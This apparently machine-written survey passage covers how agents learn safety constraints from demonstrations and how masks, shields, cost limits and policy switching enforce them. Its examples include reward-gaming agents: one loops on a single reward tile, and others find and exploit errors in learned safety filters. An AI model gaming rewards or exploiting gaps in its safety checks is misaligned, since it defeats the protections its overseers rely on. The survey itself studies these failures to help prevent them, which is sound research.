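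Mixed comparisons also leave it unclear which shared preferences are about safety. Lin and Brown acknowledge that a reward can be divided into personal and shared parts in more than one way. If every family in the data avoided films with subtitles, the agent would learn to avoid subtitles just as it would avoid gore.

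## Inferring prohibitions from good demonstrations alone

When a parent picks films instead of judging them, the recommender normally receives only permitted examples, but it can still infer prohibitions if the parent's goal is known. Suppose the 8-year-old would rate one film 0.9 and another 0.6. If the parent keeps choosing the second, the first is probably forbidden.

This evidence is stronger when the parent reliably picks the best permitted film. Suppose that when two films are both permitted, the odds of the parent picking the better one are e^(5d) to 1, where d is the difference in rating. With d = 0.3, the parent picks the worse film 18% of the time. If the agent starts with a 10% probability that the better film is forbidden, seeing the parent pick the worse film once raises that probability to 38%, twice to 77% and three times to 95%. For a more careless parent, with odds of e^d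 to 1, three such choices raise it only to 59%.

This approach is called inverse constraint learning. Most work on it comes from robotics, where a demonstrator's goal, such as taking a short route, is often easier to state than a parent's goal.

### Cheaper routes that the demonstrator passed over

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that the agent knows how the demonstrator can move and what quantity the demonstrator is minimizing, such as trajectory length. For each demonstration, their algorithm generates trajectories between the same start and goal that have a lower value of this quantity. An optimal demonstrator would have taken one of these if it were permitted, so each must contain something forbidden. The agent thus gets whole trajectories labelled "unsafe" without anyone having to judge them or carry them out.

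The algorithm divides the space into cells and sets O(z) to 1 if cell z is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. It then looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

- Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration
- Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory.

Suppose one more efficient route crosses cells A and B, another crosses B and C, and a different demonstration passes through A. Then A is permitted, so B must be forbidden, and C could be either. To check whether a cell is certainly forbidden, the algorithm sets it to permitted and looks for a solution. If none exists, every boundary consistent with the demonstrations forbids the cell.

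To narrow down which cells are forbidden, the algorithm also generates trajectories that differ from a demonstration in only a few cells. If a trajectory outperforms the demonstration and differs from it in a single cell, that cell must be forbidden.

Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there were about 33.6 million possible forbidden sets. The table shows how many remained.

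| Demonstrations | Using the demonstrated cells only | Also using cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ only in two cells, at least one of which must be forbidden. No further demonstration could show whether one or both are forbidden, or which one, because every better route that crosses one of them also crosses the other.

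The inside of a large forbidden region is also hard to learn. A route has to cross the edge to reach the middle, so a prohibition on the edge is enough to explain why the demonstrator stayed out. Chou and colleagues prove that the agent can be certain only about an outer shell no thicker than the distance the demonstrator can travel in one step. When the demonstrator is minimizing path length, a straight demonstration gives no evidence of any prohibition, because no shorter route exists.

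### The constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely

People rarely take the best possible route every time. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by assuming that better routes are more likely but not certain. If C is the set of forbidden actions and states, the probability that the demonstrator takes a permitted route ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

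P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C),

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted routes. A forbidden route has probability zero. For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ.

The rewards of the demonstrated routes don't depend on C, so the most likely constraint is the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible without ruling out a demonstration. In other words, it removes the routes the demonstrator would have been most likely to take if nothing were forbidden.

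Suppose there are ten equally good routes across a room, four of which cross a certain cell, and five demonstrations all avoid that cell. Each demonstrated route has a probability of 1/10 if the cell is permitted, but 1/6 if it is forbidden, because only six routes remain. The five demonstrations are therefore (10/6)⁵, or about 12.9, times as likely if the cell is forbidden. If it were permitted, all five would avoid it by chance 7.8% of the time.

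But forbidding another unused route always raises the likelihood. If the five demonstrations used only three different routes, forbidding the other seven would multiply the likelihood by (10/3)⁵, or about 412. With no limit on the possible constraints, the best explanation is that everything the demonstrator didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry suggest choosing constraints from a list of plausible ones or penalising large ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes this penalty in the objective, with a weight that the designer sets.

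Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one simple constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. The resulting set removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set with the same number of constraints. The algorithm stops when another constraint would hardly improve the match between predicted and demonstrated routes. With their threshold, each new constraint must remove at least about 9.5% of the remaining probability.

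This stopping rule doesn't account for the number of demonstrations. With only two demonstrations, the algorithm would still forbid the cell in the example, although both would avoid it by chance 36% of the time. This fits Scobee and Sastry's finding that false prohibitions were more common when there were fewer demonstrations.

In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had already learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three cells elsewhere as forbidden.

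### Learning the constraint with a neural network

Checking every state and action one by one is impossible when a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a neural network ζ(s, a) that gives each state-action pair a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The value of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the values of its steps. The likelihood changes with the network's parameters θ according to

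∇L(θ) = average over demonstrations of ∇ log ζ(τ) − average over the agent's trajectories of ∇ log ζ(τ).

Training alternates between teaching the agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint and updating the network to raise its values on the demonstrator's steps and lower them on the agent's. If the agent takes a shortcut that the demonstrator avoids, the values along the shortcut fall, and the agent has to find another route. Where the agent and the demonstrator behave alike, the increases and decreases cancel. An extra term pushes all values towards 1 to discourage unnecessary prohibitions.

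In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and earned a reward for each dollar tile it reached. An unconstrained agent earned more by moving back and forth on one tile. An agent that learned from demonstrations of full laps matched the demonstrator. The method also worked for two simulated robots with a forbidden area behind them, including one whose state was described by 113 numbers.

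A variant of a well-known imitation method did equally well on these tasks, but its constraints transferred less well to other robots. The researchers gave constraints learned from a four-legged robot to a simple point robot with a different goal and to a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Only agents using Anwar and colleagues' constraints performed as well as the demonstrator. Agents using constraints from the other methods committed no violations but earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraint, even though a violation ended the run. Those constraints had blocked too much, which testing only on the original task had not revealed.

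### Permitted examples and unlabelled ones

A shortcut may contain only a few forbidden steps, but the network lowers its values on every step, which can wrongly mark permitted steps near the obstacle as forbidden. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) addresses this by treating the agent's states as unlabelled instead of forbidden. Positive-unlabelled learning means learning from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both classes.

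They train a classifier to tell demonstrated states from the agent's, and then correct its output. Let f be the fraction of permitted examples that come from demonstrations. If every permitted state has the same chance f of carrying a label, then

P(permitted | s) = P(labelled | s) / f.

With f = 0.6, an output of 0.4 means the state has a 67% chance of being permitted. The cut-off for calling a state permitted falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

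This correction requires the demonstrator and the agent to visit permitted states in similar proportions, which they often don't do near an obstacle. An agent that cuts straight through the obstacle also crosses the permitted ground just before and after it, while the demonstrator goes around. Because the demonstrations contain no states on that ground, the classifier labels it forbidden.

Peng and Billard (2024) later dropped this assumption in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. Their method keeps only trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstration, and labels a state on them as forbidden if it is farther than a chosen distance from every demonstrated state. It also adds the nearest state on each trajectory to those already labelled, to bring the boundary closer to the demonstrations. It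 then trains a classifier on these states and the demonstrated ones. Once the agent has learned to avoid a region, it stops visiting it, and the classifier could then forget the prohibition, so the algorithm stores the forbidden states from earlier rounds. Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent had forgotten its penalty for the same reason.

In one test, a robot arm had to infer a speed limit from 30 demonstrations. It broke the limit in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for Anwar and colleagues' method. In a test with obstacles in three dimensions, the agent entered a forbidden area in 0.47% of steps. The learned boundary covered 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it marked as forbidden was actually forbidden. These false prohibitions did little harm in that task because the agent could go around them, but they would matter if a later task had its goal inside one.

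The chosen distance largely determines how cautious the boundary is. A distance of zero forbids nearly every state the demonstrator didn't visit, while a large one may permit states that should be forbidden. Peng and Billard acknowledge that the distance can be hard to choose, especially when a state combines quantities such as positions, angles and speeds.

### Errors about the demonstrator's reasons

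All these methods compare what the demonstrator did with what would have earned more reward, so they can't detect a prohibition on something that was never worth doing. In the example with ten routes, suppose each of the four routes through the cell earns 3 less than each of the other six, which makes it e⁻³, or about 5%, as likely. Five demonstrations that avoid the cell then multiply the likelihood of a prohibition by only 1.18, instead of 12.9. Scobee and Sastry saw this in a simulated grid where the goal was to the right of the start. Their algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and left, because demonstrators heading for the goal would rarely have moved that way anyway.

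If the agent wrongly believes that all ten routes are equally good, it still computes 12.9 and may forbid a cell that the demonstrator avoided only because the route was worse. Similarly, a parent may skip musicals because the songs are annoying, even if the parent doesn't mind the child watching them. If the agent's reward contains only the child's ratings, "no musicals" looks like a rule. The agent therefore needs to know the demonstrator's reward, including any personal dislikes that aren't part of the standard.

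Demonstrators also make mistakes. If a parent accidentally picks a forbidden film, every constraint that forbids it has a likelihood of zero, however many other choices support that constraint. Scobee and Sastry's method would then permit the film. If the parent overlooks a better film that is permitted, the agent may wrongly forbid it.

Chou and colleagues correct for demonstrators who take unnecessarily long routes. If a demonstration may be up to 10% longer than the best permitted route, a 22-metre demonstration shows only that routes shorter than 20 metres are unsafe. Routes between 20 and 22 metres may be safe. When people steered a simulated car around an obstacle, the researchers instead gave routes in this uncertain range a probability of being unsafe, which fell to zero as the route approached the length of the demonstration. The learned boundary was less accurate than in any of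 their other experiments.

### When failure is already unavoidable

A demonstrator avoids forbidden states and also states that lead inevitably to them. Suppose a driver must not hit a wall, and the car's brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A careful driver at that speed never gets closer than 40 metres to the wall, but an agent that ignores the wall does. A method that compares the two will mark the states where the car is too close to stop as forbidden, although it hasn't yet hit anything.

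The learned set may therefore be the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, which depends on the car as well as the wall. At 20 metres per second, a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second can stop in 25 metres, so the learned boundary is too strict for it. A lorry that slows by 2.5 metres per second every second needs 80 metres. If the lorry's software checks only whether the current state is forbidden, it could let the lorry come within 60 metres of the wall at that speed, when a crash is already certain.

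Scobee and Sastry's algorithm uses similar reasoning. If a constraint leaves no permitted action in some state, the algorithm also forbids every action that is certain to lead there, and repeats this until nothing changes. An agent with different brakes would need to redo this calculation, starting from the wall. It can do so only if it knows which learned prohibitions come from the wall and which come from the first car's brakes. This problem couldn't arise in Anwar and colleagues' transfer to the point robot, because their network received only positions and so couldn't learn a boundary that varied with speed.

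### Learning from several tasks

A parent choosing a bedtime film may pass over every film longer than an hour. If the same parent chooses a two-hour film for a sleepover, an agent learning from these choices learns that length alone isn't forbidden. If the parent avoids a gory film that would otherwise suit either occasion, gore is more likely to be forbidden.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use this idea to avoid boundaries that forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. They assume that the agent knows the reward for each task and that all tasks share one constraint. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

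1. For each task, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. The algorithm chooses the constraint, from a given class, that assigns the most cost to the agents' behaviour compared with the demonstrators'.

In the second step, a constraint that forbids long films scores badly because the demonstrators choose long films for sleepovers. A constraint that forbids gory films scores well as long as at least one agent still shows them.

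For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that their method can find a constraint under which the agent earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator. The agent's cost under the true constraint exceeds the demonstrator's by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero with more training rounds. The proof requires the true constraint to be in the given class, but the demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal.

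This guarantee doesn't cover a new task. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the agent can identify the constraint exactly and so use it anywhere. The number of different optimal demonstrators must equal the number of states times the number of actions, which is 200 for a grid of 25 cells with eight moves in each. The constraint must also have reduced every demonstrator's reward, and no demonstrator may behave like a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification unrealistic for most problems, and focus on matching the demonstrator's safety and reward instead.

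### Safe mixtures that need no known reward

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to know what the demonstrators wanted. It uses limits on average cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, and assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, with the weights and limits unknown.

Suppose the features are hours of viewing and number of frightening scenes per week. During term, a parent's choices average 2 hours and 6 scenes, and during the holidays they average 8 hours and 2 scenes. If both are permitted, so is any policy that averages 5 hours and 4 scenes, halfway between them. The reason is that its cost is also halfway between theirs. If two policies have costs J₁ and J₂, both at most ξ, then for any λ between 0 and 1,

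λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂ ≤ λξ + (1 − λ)ξ = ξ.

This holds for every constraint at once, whatever its weights. It also holds whatever the parent was trying to achieve, since the reward doesn't appear in the argument. The agent can therefore choose any policy whose average features are a weighted average of those in the demonstrations. These policies form a convex set, which the agent can search for the best policy for a new task.

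This set is cautious, like the tightest box around a set of approved films. It excludes a policy with 1 hour and 1 frightening scene per week, although most parents would be happy with less of both, because the agent hasn't assumed that less is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any excluded policy, some constraint consistent with the demonstrations would forbid it.

The guarantee covers only averages, so frightening scenes can still cluster in a few weeks. The agent must also estimate the demonstrators' averages from recorded behaviour. With ten features, three constraints, twenty demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's bound requires about 1,400 recorded runs from each demonstrator to keep any excess cost below 0.5, where the largest possible cost is 10, with 95% confidence.

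Kim and colleagues object that the method makes the agent repeat what demonstrators have done, so it may do badly on a new task. The objection holds if each film has its own feature, because the agent can then show only films the parent has shown. Broader features, such as the number of frightening scenes, let the agent show new films, but the guarantee then fails if the parent's standard depends on something the features omit.

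Lindner and colleagues also explain why inferring a reward function from the demonstrations isn't a safe alternative. Suppose the limit allows a forbidden film to be shown at most half the time, and that film earns 0.3 more reward than the permitted one. The best policy within the limit shows each film half the time. A reward function can make this mixture optimal only by making the two films equally good, but then showing the forbidden film every time is also optimal. Tasks also can't share one penalty for showing the forbidden film, because it would have to be exactly 0.3 in this task and exactly 0.6 in another where the forbidden film earns 0.6 more. Kim and colleagues avoid this second problem by adjusting the size of the penalty for each task.

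### Recovering from unfamiliar states and avoiding unsafe trials

Judging a whole trajectory by the product of its steps' values can make an agent too cautious, because one low-value step lowers the value of the whole trajectory. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that the agent may then have no incentive to return to safety after one doubtful step. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a large reward can lead the agent through states whose safety is uncertain.

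Their algorithm, SafeQIL, evaluates individual steps instead. It learns a Q-value for each action, the total future reward expected after taking it. In states that resemble the demonstrations, the agent receives the ordinary reward for the task. In other states it receives a penalty, so an action that leads back to familiar states has a higher value than one that leads further away.

SafeQIL also limits the value of unfamiliar actions. For each unfamiliar state, it finds the closest demonstrated state and uses the estimated value of the demonstrated action as a ceiling. If the ceiling is 5, it pushes the value of an unfamiliar shortcut estimated at 8 down towards 5 but doesn't affect one estimated at 3. Papadopoulos and Vouros derive the ceiling for a yes-or-no judgement of whether a state is safe. They note that it may not hold when the agent has only a probability of safety, so the algorithm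 applies it as a training penalty rather than a strict rule. They tested SafeQIL against other imitation and constraint-learning methods on benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. Unlike the constraint-learning methods, SafeQIL produces only a policy, so there is no separate constraint to inspect or transfer to another agent.

SafeQIL and the neural methods above learn partly by letting the agent act, so it may commit violations while it learns, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road. An existing alternative learns from a fixed set of recordings, but these must include behaviour that may have been unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations.

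Their method, Counterfactual KKT, first learns a model of how actions change the state from the demonstrations. It then uses the model to generate small changes to the demonstrated behaviour that would have earned more reward. As in Chou and colleagues' earlier work, the agent treats these improvements as evidence of a prohibition, but no one has to carry them out.

The method also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for the best solution under constraints. Suppose a driver wants to go as fast as possible and the car can reach 150 km/h, but the driver holds it at 100. At the best permitted speed, the benefit of going slightly faster must be offset by something that prevents it. The car isn't the reason, so there must be a limit at 100. If c(s, a) ≤ 0 means that an action is permitted, and λ measures how strongly the constraint holds the driver back, the conditions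 require

λ ≥ 0 and λ · c(s, a) = 0.

The constraint can therefore restrict the driver only at its boundary, where c = 0. The neural network learns a boundary that approximately satisfies these conditions at the demonstrated steps.

In simulated robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that their method learns more accurate constraints and behaves more safely than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings, while using less data. But the method depends on demonstrators going right up to the limit when doing so is worthwhile. If the driver stays at 100 out of caution where the limit is 120, the agent learns a limit of 100. The method also depends on the learned model of the car. If the model wrongly predicts that the car could take a bend faster than its tyres allow, the agent may mistake that physical limit for a rule.

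## Making later choices respect a learned boundary

An agent that has learned a boundary still needs a way to apply it to each choice. Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling adds a permission score to the reward score, so a high enough reward can outweigh a prohibition. Other methods delete forbidden actions before the agent chooses, look several steps ahead, cap the total penalty the agent can accumulate, or hand control to a second policy. None of these methods corrects mistakes in the boundary, and an agent that maximises reward tends to find those mistakes.

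### Masks

A mask deletes every available action whose estimated probability of being forbidden in the current context is above a threshold, and the agent picks the best of the rest. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and three films have probabilities of 2%, 8% and 30% and expected ratings of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The mask deletes the third film, however high its rating, and the agent shows the second. Differences in risk below the threshold don't affect the choice, so the agent takes four times the risk of the first film for an extra 0.1 in expected rating.

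If the mask deletes every action, the agent needs a default. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give one for simulated robots and vehicles in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. Their agent generates 16 candidate actions, deletes those that a neural network predicts will lead to a violation, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the candidate with the lowest predicted violation. A moving car needs a default like this because it has to do something, but a film recommender could show nothing.

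A threshold on each step doesn't limit the total risk. If every step carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 63%. With a 0.1% risk, it is still 9.5%. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested both thresholds in a grid world where the agent could slip into lava. Agents with either mask soon earned high rewards and committed only a few violations. An agent without a mask also learned the task reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training.

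### Action elimination

An agent can also learn, while acting, which actions its mask should delete. Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, tested this on Zork, a text adventure in which the player types commands. Over a thousand commands are possible at any moment, and most of them make no sense. Typing "climb the tree" where there is no tree, for example, produces an error message. The researchers used these messages to label each command 1 if it failed and 0 if it worked.

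A neural network turns the description of the scene into a vector x, and a linear bandit predicts the label for each command a. The prediction θ̂ₐ·x has a margin of error

mₐ(x) = √( β xᵀVₐ⁻¹x ),

where the matrix Vₐ grows each time the agent tries the command, which shrinks the margin in similar scenes, and β sets the level of confidence. The agent deletes the command only if

θ̂ₐ·x − mₐ(x) > ℓ,

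where ℓ is the highest average label that a valid command can have. The experiments used ℓ = 0.6. A command with a prediction of 0.7 and a margin of 0.2 therefore stays, because it might really be as low as 0.5. A command that the agent has never tried has a prediction of 0, so it stays too.

If the labels are a linear function of x, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never deletes a valid command. It tries each invalid command at most 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1 times, where u is the lowest average label of an invalid command. With β = 0.5 and u = 1, the limit is 13 tries. That is acceptable in Zork, where a failed command wastes only a turn, but a parent wouldn't accept a system that could show a forbidden film 13 times.

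The rule protects against false prohibitions. To protect against false permissions, the agent would allow an action only if θ̂ₐ·x + mₐ(x) ≤ ℓ. It would block the command with a prediction of 0.7 and any untried command with a large margin. Safe bandit algorithms use this cautious form and update their margins as they run.

The Zork results were good by the standards of 2018. With 131 commands, the agent's best score averaged 39 out of 350 after a million steps, compared with 13.5 for an earlier agent with about 150 commands. With 1,227 commands it reached 16, compared with 8.8 for an earlier agent with about 500. In a smaller quest with 215 commands, it did about as well as an agent that had only 35 relevant commands. These scores show that deleting useless actions speeds up learning, but they don't measure safety.

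### Shields

A mask that checks one step at a time can let an agent reach a state where every available action is forbidden. Suppose a hospital robot can turn from the lobby into a three-cell corridor that ends at a ward it must not enter. It must not stop in the corridor, which is a fire escape, or reverse, because people may be walking behind it. The mask permits each move from the lobby through to cell 3, but there the robot can only stop, reverse or enter the ward, and all three are forbidden.

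A shield avoids this by working backwards from the dead end, much as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does. It starts with the set of states in which nothing forbidden has happened, then repeatedly removes any state where no permitted action is certain to lead to a state still in the set. This removes cell 3, then cell 2, then cell 1, but keeps the lobby because the robot may wait there. The shield allows only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the remaining set, so it blocks the turn into the corridor even though the turn itself violates nothing.

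In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build such shields from a safety rule and a simplified model of everything the environment might do. The rule uses a formal language that can express conditions such as "never" and "for the next three steps". The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses.

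Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield won't open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the highest safe level is 99. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

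Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some behaviour consistent with the model could lead to a violation, and that the rule holds during and after training if the model covers everything the environment can do. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second but the model didn't allow for it, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the tank to 102. A shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training, because an agent whose unsafe choices never took effect may keep making them.

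These proofs take the safety rule as given. When the rule is a learned boundary, a shield that looks ahead can spread the boundary's errors. If the boundary wrongly permits entering the ward, the shield allows travel along the whole corridor. A single wrongly forbidden cell in a corridor to the pharmacy makes the shield block the entire route.

A shield can also learn its model of the environment. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its model during training. At first every action seemed unsafe, so the shield relied on a fallback rule, and the first update changed its behaviour the most. In most environments, the agent committed about as many violations as an agent whose shield had the true model, although the adaptive shield kept it to narrower routes.

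Keswani and colleagues replace the backward search with a neural network trained on recorded behaviour. The network estimates

V(s) = minimum over policies of the maximum over time of h(sₜ),

where h is 25 for a violation and −1 otherwise. This is the worst that will still happen if the agent behaves as safely as possible from state s. The true value would be 25 in every corridor cell and −1 in the lobby, so a positive value marks a state from which the agent can't avoid a violation. The method works without a model of the environment, but it has no guarantee that the estimates are right.

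### Limits on total cost

Masks and shields filter single actions. A cost limit applies to the whole policy, and the agent has to find the policy that earns the most reward within it. The usual method subtracts the excess cost from the reward at a price λ, called the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( C(π) − ξ ).

Here J(π) is the expected reward of policy π, C(π) is its expected cost according to the learned boundary, and ξ is the limit. The agent improves the policy at the current price and then adjusts the price:

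λ ← max( 0, λ + η( C(π) − ξ ) ),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

Suppose a forbidden film earns 0.9, a permitted one earns 0.6, and the limit is one forbidden film in ten evenings, so ξ = 0.1. The recommender shows the forbidden film whenever λ is below 0.3. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at zero, each forbidden film raises λ by 0.09 and each permitted film lowers it by 0.01. The first four films are forbidden, which takes λ to 0.36. Seven permitted films bring it down to 0.29, and the recommender shows a forbidden one again. From then on, every tenth film is forbidden, as the limit allows, and the child sees about 36 forbidden films a year.

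With a limit of zero, the penalty would never fall, and the recommender would stop after three forbidden films. But that limit is hard to meet when the cost estimate is noisy, and many applications allow a positive one. Because a positive limit applies to the average across runs, violations can cluster in a few of them.

*Saute RL* (2022) shows how far single runs can exceed the average. In its Car Goal task, a simulated car had to reach a target while avoiding hazards. The table gives the safety cost per episode during training.

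| Method | Average | Exceeded in 10% of episodes | Exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with PID control | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on the average of the worst episodes | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID control reduced the average cost, but its bad episodes had the highest costs of any method. Sauté adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. Sauté's task score was close to those of the other methods.

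The multiplier also responds slowly. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the standard update to a controller that reacts only to the sum of past errors. Many violations happen before λ is high enough to change the policy, and λ then keeps rising until the policy has adapted. The paper adds a term for the current excess and one for how fast the cost is changing, the "P" and "D" of PID control, which damp the resulting swings.

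A single Lagrange multiplier, the weight placed on constraint violations, also treats all states alike. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that sets a separate multiplier for each state. Such a network can worsen the swings in training and wrongly raise the multiplier in safe areas near a hazard. The paper proposes adding a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect without waiting for the multiplier to rise.

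### Switching between policies

An agent can also keep two complete policies, one that earns reward and one that behaves acceptably, and decide at each step which to follow. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, tested this on Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. After eating a capsule, it can eat ghosts for a short time and earns 200 points for each. The agent had to learn from demonstrations that it must not eat ghosts.

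A program supplied 100 demonstrations that avoided eating ghosts, with 3% of moves made at random to imitate human error. Inverse reinforcement learning turned them into a reward function with a large penalty for eating ghosts. The agent trained one policy on this function and another on the ordinary score. The first averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, while the second averaged 1,676 points.

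A contextual bandit then chose between the policies at every step. Its context was the distance to the nearest ghost that could be eaten, plus a constant. It learned from a blend of the two rewards, with weight w on the learned constraint and 1 − w on the score. The blend included each policy's estimate of future reward. After 100 training games at a moderate weight, the bandit followed the acceptable policy whenever any ghost could be eaten and the score-seeking policy otherwise. An observer could see which policy was in control at each step.

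The weight w again sets how much the learned penalty counts against the game's reward. When w was 0.215 or less, the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A rough calculation puts the change near w = 0.18. After rescaling, the learned penalty for a ghost was about 930 points, and at that weight the immediate gain of 200(1 − w) equals the immediate penalty of 930w. The remaining difference may come from the estimates of future reward. The change is abrupt because every ghost carries the same penalty.

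An agent can also switch to the acceptable policy too late. In Pac-Man, that policy can steer away from a ghost, but in the corridor, a robot that switches in cell 2 has already lost its last chance to avoid a violation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a method that bases the switch on the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of a known safe policy. The agent can then switch while the safe policy can still keep the episode within its budget.

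### Why maximising reward finds the errors

Suppose a catalogue contains 1,000 permitted and 1,000 forbidden films, and a mask lets through every permitted film and 1% of the forbidden ones. The mask classifies 1,990 of the 2,000 films correctly, an accuracy of 99.5%. But ten forbidden films are still available to the agent, and it picks one whenever that film has the highest expected rating of those let through.

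How often that happens depends on the ratings. If permitted and forbidden films have the same spread of ratings, the top film is forbidden in ten cases out of 1,010, or about 1%. If instead the ratings of permitted films are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and those of forbidden films between 0 and 1, each of the ten has a 20% chance of outranking every permitted film. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A mask with a tenth of the errors would leave one forbidden film and still give a violation rate of about 20%.

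Average accuracy hides this problem because it weights every film equally, while the agent picks only the film at the top of the list. The problem is worst for forbidden actions that the agent would otherwise want to take, which are the ones that make a boundary necessary.

If most actions are forbidden, reward isn't even needed to produce many violations. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for an agent that samples many candidates and accepts one that passes an imperfect filter. If p is the share of permitted candidates and α is the share of forbidden ones that pass, the probability that the accepted candidate is permitted approaches

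p / ( p + (1 − p)α ).

This ceiling is 99% when p = 0.5 and α = 0.01, but only about 50% when p = 0.01 and α is unchanged. Drawing more candidates cannot raise it. False prohibitions impose no such ceiling, because some permitted candidates will still pass if enough are drawn.

Selection also makes the risk estimates misleading. Suppose their errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation e, and a film's true risk is e above the threshold. The film passes only if its estimate is too low by more than e, which happens 16% of the time. When it passes, the estimate is too low by 1.53e on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this figure for harmful changes to an AI system that look like improvements. An agent that trusts the estimates for the films that pass therefore underestimates its risk. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in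 Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, but the predicted benefit of the policy chosen with it can be wrong by any amount.

Searching through more options makes a rare scoring error more likely to affect the agent's choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs. The rarest appears 0.5% of the time and has a true reward of 0.10, but a faulty measure gives it the highest score. The agent draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows, the true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as n approaches 4,096. The rarest output has about a 5% chance of appearing in ten draws and a 99% chance in a thousand.

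### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared agents' estimates of future cost with the average cost over 1,000 simulated episodes. Both Stooke and colleagues' PID method and another standard algorithm consistently underestimated future cost during training.

They attribute this to how an agent learns costs while trying to reduce them. Suppose a state has two actions, each with a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The estimates are right on average, but the lower of the two averages 9. An agent that always uses the lower estimate therefore underestimates the state's cost, and carries the error into its estimates for the states that lead there. Forbidden actions with high rewards then look safe, and the agent takes them.

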